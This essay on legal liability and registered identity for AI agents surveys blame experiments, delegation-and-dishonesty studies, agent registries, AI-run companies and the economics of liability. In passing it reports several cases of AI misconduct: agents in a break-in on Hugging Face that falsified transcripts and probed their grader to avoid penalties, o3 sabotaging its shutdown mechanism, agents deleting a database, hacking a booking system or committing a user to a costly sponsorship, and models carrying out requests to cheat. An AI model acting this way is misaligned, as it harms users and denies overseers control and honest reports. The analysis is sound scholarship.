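A court can't order software to pay, so jurors who blame an AI must reassign that blame. Supporters of the legal claim that an AI is an object tend to assume that the blame will go to the company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four incidents, which included a fake kidnapping made with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the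 company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of the participants whose answers passed the checks gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One of them gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

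When the AI was no longer an option, its share often went elsewhere. One participant's answers changed like this:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| After learning that the AI can't be at fault | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The company's share of the blame fell even though there was one fewer party to blame. How often the victim or user took on too much blame depends on how one thinks the AI's share should be reassigned. If all of it should go to the company, some went to the victim or user instead in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. If it should be split among the remaining parties in proportion to the blame they already had, the victim or user received more than that in 26 of 95 judgments.

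The lower figure is safer because the company had done nothing to cause the harm in two of the four accidents, and a juror who assigned it no fault in those cases may have been right. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without learning anything new, and some people change their answers when asked again. The participants did not hear from lawyers or deliberate together, as a real jury would.

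Even so, this is the closest test so far of what laws like Idaho's and Utah's might do in court. Declaring that an AI is not a person means it can't be sued, but jurors may then blame the customer who typed the request or the person who was hurt. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who were careless with generative AI, which would let a victim collect the whole award from either of them. This would help when jurors blame a user who has no money, but not when they blame the victim, whose award would shrink.

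### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish describes a similar pattern in well-known accidents and the news coverage of them. The nearest human takes the blame, and the technology's reputation survives. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs damage to protect the driver.

One was the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because of automation, while their instruments gave confusing readings. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but blaming only them ignores the people who designed the automation, decided how it would hand back control and trained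 the crew.

Aviation law encourages this focus. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that American regulations make pilots responsible for a flight even while software controls almost everything the aircraft does. The rule is reasonable because passengers want somebody on board who has the authority and the duty to act. It becomes unfair when the duty is much larger than the pilot's power to prevent an accident.

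Calling an AI agent a tool encourages the same mistake, because the logs show who used it and who approved each step. The decision to skip a safety test may have been made months earlier at another company, which has lawyers and keeps its own records. Holding people responsible for what AI does can then mean blaming the least powerful person present. That person may be a clerk who approved hundreds of steps without time to read them, or the engineer whom Amazon implicitly blamed for the Kiro outage. Firing either of them would satisfy a demand for human responsibility without changing the agent.

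Elish's cases show that this happens but not how often, and Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have done the opposite, blaming the developer heavily and the user less. This may be because participants read a sentence describing the developer's failure, whereas after a real accident investigators can often see the operator's actions first. But Nguyen and colleagues' participants also knew about all the parties, and some still shifted the AI's blame to the user, so better information would probably solve only part of the problem.

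### Vague orders

The experiments on blame concern bystanders, but people who hand a task to a machine may also behave differently. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on this, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In most of them, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

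In the first two studies, with 597 and 801 people, honesty depended heavily on how they instructed the machine:

| How people handled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

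To cheat by writing rules, a person has to enter something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, the person can ask for profit, and the machine produces the false reports. The dial slightly exaggerates the contrast, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and moving it one notch from there counted as partial cheating. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

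In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between the two. When the researchers replaced the dice with a tax return, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and humans to declare 85%. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show that people ask machines for more dishonesty than they would ask of a human assistant.

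Human and AI helpers differed much more. Human helpers carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice game. Adding an explicit ban on cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty did much less. The four models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old by late 2026, and newer models may refuse more often.

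Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people behave better in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The incentives differed, because a player in that game could gain from a machine that cooperated reliably, while lying about a die roll always earned the liar more money.

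Köbis and colleagues did not compare the word "tool" with the word "agent", so their results are not direct evidence about the label. They do support the objection that Ferguson's audit trails could miss a vague order, since a log of the dice game would record only that somebody had turned a dial towards profit. The stakes in the game were at most 60 cents. With higher stakes, people might be more careful, since they could lose their job for lying, but they might also be more tempted to lie.

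### Checking ALEX-3's work

Emma Wiles, who studies workplace AI at Boston University, has offered a psychological argument for calling AI a "tool". PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* quotes her telling an interviewer that when a spreadsheet contains an error, people think they made a mistake, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think that Steve made it.

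In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on managers in human resources and finance. Each manager had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. Everyone got the same documents, but some managers read that they had used an AI tool to write them, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and some that a human employee called Alex had. In the full sample of 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on how well they checked the documents, whether they asked for another review, or whom they held accountable.

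The label mattered among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, as 23% did in the initial survey. When the author was described to these managers as an AI employee instead of a tool, their combined score for finding real errors and avoiding false alarms fell by 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. The share of responsibility they gave themselves fell by 9 percentage points, and the share they gave the AI rose by 8. They were also 22 points more likely to pay for an additional review. Asking for help is sensible for someone who has checked badly, though Wiles and colleagues treat it as weaker oversight. Labelling the author as human produced no such drop in the score, so the managers were not simply leaving the checking to a subordinate.

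This is probably the best evidence that calling AI a tool helps oversight, and it is fairly weak. If the same share of managers in the experiment had AI on their charts, the subgroup contained about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. Companies that put software on their charts also differ from others in many ways. The researchers checked several of these differences, including size, industry and use of AI, and found that none explained the pattern, but they couldn't randomly assign companies to use such charts. The consulting firm BCG, whose staff co-wrote the study, doesn't mention the subgroup in its short summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). The summary says managers found 18% fewer errors when AI "was framed as an employee", which a reader would take to mean managers in general.

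The word "tool" could also make people less careful. Hardly anyone checks a calculator, although we check spreadsheets because we know we may have typed the wrong formula. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers did several flight tasks on a computer while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The experiment didn't vary what the system was called, and nobody seems to have tested whether supervisors of AI agents check less after hearing that the agent is dependable equipment.

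More effort might not be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident when they missed defects as when they caught them. Even under the tool label, the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment averaged only 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A different label could improve that slightly, but a checklist of likely errors might improve it more.

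### Judges, regulators and engineers

Almost all of these participants were ordinary members of the public, students or office managers, mostly in the United States, and each took part in one or two sessions. The people whose reactions matter most to the dispute were largely missing. None of the experiments tested whether judges find a company less liable, or regulators open fewer investigations, when the company's lawyers say that "the agent" acted. Nor did any test whether engineers who call their product a tool build fewer alarms and off-switches into it. Mock jurors are the nearest substitute, but Nguyen and colleagues varied the legal rules the jurors heard, not what the machine was called.

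The effects of long exposure are unknown too. Hearing every day that an AI agent called Kevin made a mistake may affect an employee more than reading a single article about a model that "thinks" would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, calls for controlled studies and for research that follows people over time.

Paul Ohm's advice to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" would be a good basis for an experiment. Researchers could give judges three versions of the same account of the Hugging Face break-in, using "AI agent", "OpenAI employee" or "OpenAI's software". They could then ask each judge what OpenAI should have foreseen and how much it should pay. Security engineers could read the same versions and say which safeguards they would add before the next test.

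## Registered identities for AI agents

People can't hold an AI agent's owner accountable without finding the owner, whatever they call the agent. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, but a company with more to hide might have stayed silent. Some engineers, lawyers and officials therefore want agents to carry an identifier that others can check.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity links an agent's actions to a human who can answer for them. Thick identity identifies the agent itself as one lasting unit, so that a court could fine it or take away its permissions. Engineers are already building parts of thin identity, but thick identity is still mostly an idea in law journals.

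### Buying a chair with a registered agent

Suppose the office manager's purchasing assistant finds a $240 chair at a shop it has never used. Nobody yet runs a complete system for such a purchase, but researchers have published designs for most of the steps.

The company first registers the assistant. The entry gives the company's name, an emergency contact, and a public key, which is a long number that anyone may read. The assistant's software holds a matching private key and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since.

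*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and nine co-authors, proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as a registration number identifies one particular Boeing 747. The ID would also link to information about that type of system, including any safety certificates, and to someone who can shut the system down if it malfunctions. Chan and his co-authors think IDs matter most for systems that spend money or contact real people, so a chatbot that only helps with homework might not need one.

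Next, the manager signs a statement that the assistant acts for the company and may buy office furniture for up to $300 an order until 31 December. Tobin South and co-authors, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), would split this statement into three tokens, or small signed files. One identifies the user, another the agent, and the third lists what the user allows the agent to do. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let someone sign in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read a calendar without learning the owner's password.

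Most people don't write permissions in a form that software can enforce. South and his co-authors propose translating an instruction such as "nothing too expensive" into precise rules that a person can audit. But if the translation is wrong, the shop will receive a valid permission for something the manager didn't want.

The shop's software checks the signatures against the register, confirms that nobody has cancelled the permission, and compares the price with the limit. The chair passes, but a $900 desk would fail because it exceeds the limit. Arbel and colleagues note that web browsers already do something similar billions of times a day when they confirm a site's identity. The shop doesn't have to guess what the assistant may buy, as it often must under the law of apparent authority. This kind of verification could have helped CSX, the railway company that took a bad cheque from a man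 with a borrowed email address.

The shop and the company each keep a copy of the signed order. An agent that tampers with its owner's log can't alter the shop's copy unless it also breaks into the shop's systems. The second copy matters because METR found that some agents in the July incident had falsified parts of their transcripts.

If the assistant starts ordering a chair every hour, the manager can revoke its permission, and every shop that checks for permission will refuse the next order. The assistant will still be running, though, and can do anything that doesn't require permission.

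If the assistant's constant requests crash the shop's website for a day, the shop can take the identifier from its log to the registry, which names the company, though it may require a court order first. Investigators can follow the signatures back to the manager who gave the permission. They still have to decide whether the manager, the company or the developer was at fault.

| Step | What already exists | What people are still proposing |
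|---|---|---|
| Registration | Registers of companies and web addresses | A public register of AI agents |
| Signed statement | Tokens that give an app limited access to an account | A common token that names the agent, its user and its limits |
| Check | Certificates for websites, approval of card payments | A legal duty to check agents |
| Log | Each company's own records | Signed records that both sides keep in the same format |
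| Revocation | Cancelling a token at the service that issued it | Cancelling an agent's permissions everywhere at once |
| Tracing | Court orders to internet and payment companies | Looking up the owner from the agent's identifier |

### What governments have done so far

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, does much of the public work. On 5 February 2026, it proposed demonstrating how companies could use products already on the market to identify agents and control their access, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Twelve days later, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a wider programme of industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents.

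NIST has since published advice. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. NIST (2026) then finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for designing such a foundation. None of this advice requires a company to register an agent or a shop to check one.

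Some products cover part of the process. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform controls an agent's identity, authority and access while it runs, with optional hardware monitoring, as Jadhav reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026). That mainly helps the company that installs it. A shop selling to an agent needs an identifier that it can check for itself. Even US federal agencies had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to Doug Cossa, an intelligence official cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

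Liina Vahtras, who has headed Estonia's e-Residency programme, has also proposed registering agents. The programme gives foreigners a digital identity with which they can sign contracts and run an Estonian company from abroad, but it doesn't make them citizens or let them live in the country. A state can therefore vouch for who someone is without changing that person's status. In November 2017, Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 ID cards because of a flaw in their chips. A register of agents would also need a way to suspend many identities at once, since one flaw in a popular model could affect every agent built on it.

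None of these systems treats an agent as a person. They work like a number plate, which helps the police find whoever is responsible for a car without giving the car rights or implying that it chose to speed. People who call AI a tool can therefore accept thin identity. It also fixes a weakness in their view, because a rule that some human is always responsible does little for a victim who can't find that human.

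Identifying an AI agent's owner is only a first step for someone who has suffered a loss. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that NIST's safety playbook leaves victims exposed.

### When finding the owner isn't enough

Arbel and colleagues want thin identity but think agents themselves must also be accountable. An owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a rich owner who is easy to find may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. A penalty then can't make that owner more careful, though it might lead them to use fewer agents.

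Arbel and colleagues ask readers to imagine that a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Walmart. The company may have had no warning and can't watch every employee all the time. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the crime simply by not committing it, so the law needs a way to influence the employee directly. They think the law also needs a way to directly influence an AI agent that makes thousands of choices no human reviews.

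This depends on agents responding to penalties. Arbel and colleagues say agents can do so without feeling fear or wanting anything in the human sense. An agent that pursues a goal already switches methods when one becomes slow or expensive, and a fine makes harmful methods more expensive. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal incentives and see how language models react.

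The July break-in provides some support from outside a simulation, though it isn't reassuring. The agents expected the automated marking to penalize them, and they responded by looking for clues about how it worked. A penalty can give an agent a reason to avoid getting caught as well as a reason to behave well.

### Which one is the agent?

A court that wants to penalise an agent has to know where the agent begins and ends. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user accepts an app's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. A Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out small Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent named in the logs.

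Better logs would show which program did what, but not how many agents there were. Arbel and colleagues explain why this matters using the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame for whatever either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law should count two agents in the first case and one in the second, so the right count depends on which agents share goals.

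There are at least four candidates for the unit that counts as one AI agent:

| What counts as the agent? | What would a penalty do? | Why might it miss? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the trained numbers that make up a model | Withdraw the model | Many other customers use the same model for harmless work |
| One running copy of the model | Shut down that copy | Another copy can take over at once |
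| The session, one continuous task with its own memory | End the task | It may have finished before anybody noticed the harm |
| The account through which the agent acts | Freeze the account | Several agents can share one account, and one agent can use several |

The July break-in fits none of them well. Withdrawing the models would have penalised the agents that refused to join as well as those that attacked Hugging Face. Penalising each session separately would have missed the cooperation between the attackers.

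Arbel and colleagues think it also matters what an AI treats as itself. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading an added sentence saying that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern for survival to their copies. That is possible, but the sentence also made the situation more dramatic, and a model trained on stories about AI might respond to the drama.

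### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. They propose this instead of trying to discover which unit is the real agent. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that take decisions through software, so the legal change may be smaller than it sounds.

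An AI with the company's master key could spend its money and issue limited permissions to other AIs, called sub-agents. One sub-agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Anything an AI did with these credentials would count as the company's own act. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic", meaning that they were acting for their own purposes and not the employer's. An A-corp could not use this defence for a sub-agent, because the law wouldn't recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor.

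Arbel and colleagues expect property ownership to solve the counting problem. An AI needs computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp's money pays for it. The AI with the master key therefore has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, to monitor the others, and to avoid lawsuits that would empty the account. If it trusts the wrong AI, the company will probably run out of money and close. The companies that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and a court could deter them with a fine without knowing how many copies are inside.

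This is most plausible for an agent that runs a business over many years, such as one that manages a warehouse. A fine in two years' time would not deter an agent whose only goal is to book a flight by Friday. Weeding out badly organised companies through bankruptcy would also be hard on their creditors and on anyone they harmed before failing. And the human owner might withdraw the profits and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and suggest that a sensible owner would let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals, but many owners may not want to.

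A-corps would also do less about mistakes than about deliberate misconduct. PocketOS's agent said it had guessed that its deletion would affect only test data. An agent with something to lose might have checked, or it might have been just as confident. If PocketOS had owned the A-corp, it would have been suing its own property for the lost data. If Cursor had owned the A-corp, PocketOS would have had someone else to sue, but a law making Cursor liable would have done the same.

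### Registration is not legal identity

An A-corp would be a legal person, like an ordinary company. Alexander and colleagues call this fictional personhood, because the law creates such a person and can abolish it. Human beings have the other kind of personhood, in which the law recognises someone who already exists. They call that recognition "legal identity". In the United Nations definition, it normally starts with birth registration and ends with a death certificate. It usually brings basic rights, including those to life and due process.

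Registered identity and legal identity are easy to confuse because their names are similar. A registered identity for an agent can be a number in a database, while a legal identity in this sense would give the agent rights against the people who run the database. Alexander and colleagues insist that no entity can be both kinds of person, so an A-corp wouldn't be a first step towards legal identity for the AIs inside it. They worry that treating every future AI system as an object could make the law contradict itself, for example if people try to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

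Counting is harder for legal identity than for A-corps, because a legislature can decide what counts as the same company but can't settle by law which of eighteen copies is the being whose life the law protects. Alexander and colleagues would consider personhood only for future systems that are "suitably advanced, suitably individuated", which probably excludes agents that split into copies and vanish after a task.

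Legal identity could also make an agent harder to switch off. The office manager can now cancel the purchasing assistant's permissions without a hearing, but an agent with legal identity might be entitled to one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that the law could require an off-switch even in AI systems that had the fundamental rights of natural persons, because suspending a system is reversible if its weights and current state are stored. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. The distinction is sensible, but somebody would have to store every suspended agent, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single set of tests, according to METR's report.

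### Registration without personhood

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) rejects both kinds of personhood for AI. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is the physicist who wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. They argue that natural personhood requires an enduring subject of experience that can feel happiness and pain. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built. They also argue that even a conscious system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that this problem gets worse as systems become more like swarms. Hoel and Aguirre treat the difficulty of counting AIs as a reason to deny them personhood, while Arbel and colleagues want to use personhood to solve it.

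Hoel and Aguirre oppose companies run by AI, arguing that rights are a way of escaping control. Companies have acquired many of the rights of persons over several centuries, and in the United States they can spend money to influence elections. An AI that ran a company would be able to use all these rights. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) warns that this could begin in 2027, because of proposals in Delaware and elsewhere to allow companies led and run by AI.

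Whether A-corps are dangerous depends largely on whether lawmakers can grant them some rights and withhold the rest. Leibo and colleagues think they can, and give the example of an agent that faces penalties but has no vote. Hoel and Aguirre expect almost any right to become a means of getting more. Courts have let people sue ships for centuries without this leading to rights such as the vote, but an AI, unlike a ship, can argue for its own rights.

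Arbel and colleagues answer the fear of losing control by saying that humans could tax A-corps, restrict them and vote on the rules. That answer is weaker if A-corps can fund election campaigns. A legislature could try to create A-corps without the right to do this, but the US Supreme Court has ruled that the constitutional protection of free speech covers companies' political spending, so courts might strike down the restriction.

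Hoel and Aguirre still want AI systems on a register. They also recommend that natural persons control these systems and that humans be able to read the systems' decisions in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. They want developers to choose designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which would make it easier to deny AI systems rights in good conscience.

Their scheme is a stricter version of thin identity because a controller must be able to direct and stop the agent, whereas an owner might do nothing but collect the profits. Readable decisions would help a court work out who was at fault, although an agent's written reasons may not be what led to its decisions.

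### Getting round the register

A register can't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model and running it unregistered on their own computer. It works only if others refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough businesses would do so voluntarily, because some want the sale and others would rather not know, so they would eventually require agents to carry registration and businesses to check it. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

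That law would still leave two large gaps. First, it would place no new burden on people who act for themselves, so an unregistered agent could pose as a person using a web browser. A shop could keep such agents out only by making its customers prove that they are human. Second, an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't identify itself first. OpenAI's agents never asked Hugging Face for permission. An identifier might have helped investigators if the services the agents used along the way had required one.

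Stolen credentials cause a different problem. A signature shows that someone used a private key, but not who used it. If a thief's agent orders chairs with the purchasing assistant's key, the trail will lead to the assistant's owner. The more people trust the register, the harder it may be for that owner to show that someone else placed the order. An A-corp would be even worse off, since anything signed with its key counts as its own act. This rule gives an A-corp a strong reason to guard its key, but it is harsh on one whose key is stolen despite good precautions.

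Better handling of tokens would reduce the risk. Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026) reports that the September guidelines, which NIST wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. A token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it in an old file. But PocketOS's agent needed only about nine seconds to delete the database, so once an agent has a live token, the token's scope matters more than its lifetime. If Railway had limited that token to web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the database.

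A register also threatens privacy. Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a credit card, where the shop sees a valid card and only the bank knows whose it is unless a court orders disclosure. This hides the customer's name but may still reveal their habits. A pharmacy and a debt adviser that see the same identifier can tell they are dealing with the same person's agent.

The registry could issue a different identifier for each site and keep the list that connects them. But if every site consults the registry at each visit, the registry will have a record of where everyone's agents go, which both hackers and governments will want. Hoel and Aguirre's readable decisions could reveal even more, because an agent's reasons for choosing a particular chair might include its owner's back trouble. Keeping those reasons with the owner and releasing them only to a court would help, but an owner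 with something to hide would then control the evidence.

Spending limits written into permissions are harder to enforce when an agent uses sub-agents. Suppose the assistant splits its work among seventeen copies and lets each spend up to $100. Every order could pass the shop's check, and the company could still spend $1,700. The permission needs one limit that all seventeen share, and somebody has to keep a running total of their spending while they are all buying.

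Sub-agents are easier to trace when each permission carries the signature of whoever granted it. Investigators can then follow the signatures from a copy back to the assistant, and from there to the manager. They can't follow them further when an agent uses a service whose own agents sign nothing. In the 2030 story, a network-mapping service says that its AIs merely relay data from users. A-corps would help here only if that service had to use one too.

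The names in a register may be false or useless. Someone could pay a student $50 to register an agent, or register it to a company that belongs to another company abroad. Arbel and colleagues would require A-corps to disclose their human owners and publicly record every change of ownership. That is stricter than the rule for many American companies. Delaware doesn't ask for the owners' names when someone forms a limited liability company, and the US Treasury currently exempts companies formed in the United States from reporting who ultimately owns them. A register that listed only a company's name would fall short of thin identity as Arbel and colleagues define it, and a victim might still be unable to find a person behind the agent.

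Hoel and Aguirre's demand for control by a natural person would exclude the student if somebody tests it. A registrar could telephone the named controller without warning and ask them to pause the agent within ten minutes. A student who had sold a signature for $50 would fail this test, but a junior employee with the password would pass, even if the company had made clear that nobody should ever use it. That employee would then take the blame after an accident. So the registrar should also ask whose approval the controller needs before switching the agent off, and register that person instead.

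## What each arrangement does to the incentive for safety

Putting a controller's name in a register protects people only if the prospect of being found makes someone more careful. Economists who study liability treat it as a price. A company that must pay for the harm its AI agent does has a reason to spend on preventing that harm, up to the amount it expects to save.

Suppose a developer sells an agent to a payroll company, which uses it to pay the staff of hundreds of other firms. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent sends a month's wages to the wrong accounts and the workers lose $10 million. For $50,000, the developer could add a check that holds back payments to any account number that has recently changed, which would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm (the probability times the loss) would fall from $200,000 to $50,000. That reduction of $150,000 is more than the check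 costs, so someone should pay for it.

Whether anyone does depends on how much of the $150,000 the buyer would otherwise have to pay. The table assumes strict liability and a company that cares only about money.

| Who is liable? | What the check saves them | Do they buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, for the whole loss | $150,000 | Yes |
| The developer, for 30% of the loss | $45,000 | No |
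| The developer, for the whole loss, but victims can trace it in only 30% of cases | $45,000 | No |
| The same developer, once a registry raises tracing to 60% | $90,000 | Yes |
| A company run by the agent itself, with $1 million in assets | $15,000 | No |

The developer buys this check only if it expects to pay at least a third of the loss. A registry that raised the tracing rate from 10% to 30% would help some victims get paid but wouldn't change the developer's decision. If the check cost $140,000, it would still be worth having, but only a developer that expected to pay more than 93% of the loss would buy it.

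Courts could compensate for poor tracing by raising the damages. If victims can trace 30% of accidents to the developer, making it pay about $33 million for each traced accident would give it the right incentive. But a company without $33 million would ignore most of that threat.

### Being careful and doing less

Under a negligence rule, a developer that installs the check owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so installing it removes the developer's entire expected liability. If victims can trace the developer 30% of the time, that liability is $60,000, and the developer buys the check. Negligence can therefore encourage more care than strict liability when defendants are hard to find, provided the court can tell that the check was missing and that a careful developer would have installed it.

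Negligence does less than strict liability to limit how much of a risky activity people undertake, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. Suppose the payroll agent earns the business $80,000 a year before the cost of the check. With the check, the business makes a profit of $30,000, and nobody is negligent. But the workers bear the remaining $50,000 of expected harm, so running the agent makes people $20,000 worse off overall. Strict liability would make the business pay for that harm, so it would have to raise its price or stop using the agent.

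The amount of activity matters a good deal for AI agents because companies are now deciding which human jobs to give them. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* reports security expert Bruce Schneier's worry that employers will replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI if doing so also frees them from paying for mistakes. A payroll company that was liable for its clerks' errors but not for its agent's would have a reason to replace the clerks with the agent even if the agent made more errors. Ayres and Balkin propose that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using software in place of a person, which would remove that reason.

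### The user, the developer or both

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, a Lawfare article, Herbosch (2025) argues that users should be held responsible for harm when they understood the risk. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate but treats a patient based only on its output could have prevented the mistake by using ordinary medical judgment. If developers had to pay for every such case, they might withdraw imperfect tools that help the patients of more careful doctors. Herbosch wants users' responsibility to grow with their ability to make an informed decision about deploying the system.

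This case for user liability is limited. Herbosch considers the developer the usual "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, because the developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost across all its customers. The payroll company would have to build its own check outside the agent, which wouldn't be worth doing if it cost $200,000.

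Making the payroll company pay for all accident losses could still lead the developer to build the check. The company would save $150,000 a year by using an agent with the check, so it should be willing to pay the developer up to that much extra for one. But this works only if the company knows the risk. If it thinks accidents are a tenth as likely as they are, it will offer at most $15,000, and the developer won't build the check. A duty to warn customers would help, though Herbosch doubts that developers can explain the risks of very complex systems well enough for a warning to work.

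Many users know much less than a payroll company. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. He would have had almost no reason to expect that from such a request. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear such risks. Its example is a prompt injection attack, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

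Sometimes either the user or the developer could have prevented the harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman could have told the agent not to commit to anything, but if the developer had made it ask before signing anything, every other customer would have been protected too.

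Sharing the loss can leave both parties with too little reason to act, even in a case like that, where it seems fair. If the payroll company bears 70% of the loss, the check would save it $105,000, but it can't install the check. The developer can, but would save only $45,000. They could solve this with a contract in which the payroll company pays just over $5,000 toward the check, enough to make it worthwhile for the developer. Such bargains are easiest between two companies that both know the risk, but the workers who would lose their wages have no part in the negotiation.

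Joint liability, which lets victims collect everything from either company, gives the developer a stronger incentive when its customers are poor. If the payroll company would go bankrupt after an accident, the developer expects to pay the whole $10 million, so it buys the check. It also has a reason to find out whether its customers could pay for an accident.

How courts treat causation can also distort these incentives. A victim in a negligence case normally has to show that the missing precaution more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose the best available check costs $50,000 a year and cuts the risk of an accident from 2% to 1.2%, saving $80,000 in expected losses. Because the check would have prevented only 40% of accidents, the workers would lose every case, and the developer would have no reason to buy it. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice,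 under which the defendant pays the damages multiplied by the probability that its fault caused them. A developer that skipped the check would then owe $4 million after each accident. With a 2% chance of an accident each year, its expected liability would be $80,000 a year, the same amount the check saves.

Herbosch also argues that society should bear part of the risk, because early use of AI produces improvements that benefit people later. That may justify some public support, but lower liability seems a poor way to provide it. If courts excused the developer from 70% of the loss, the check would save the developer only $45,000, so the developer would leave it out. A research grant would support the technology without weakening the incentive to include the check.

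### A company with $1 million to lose

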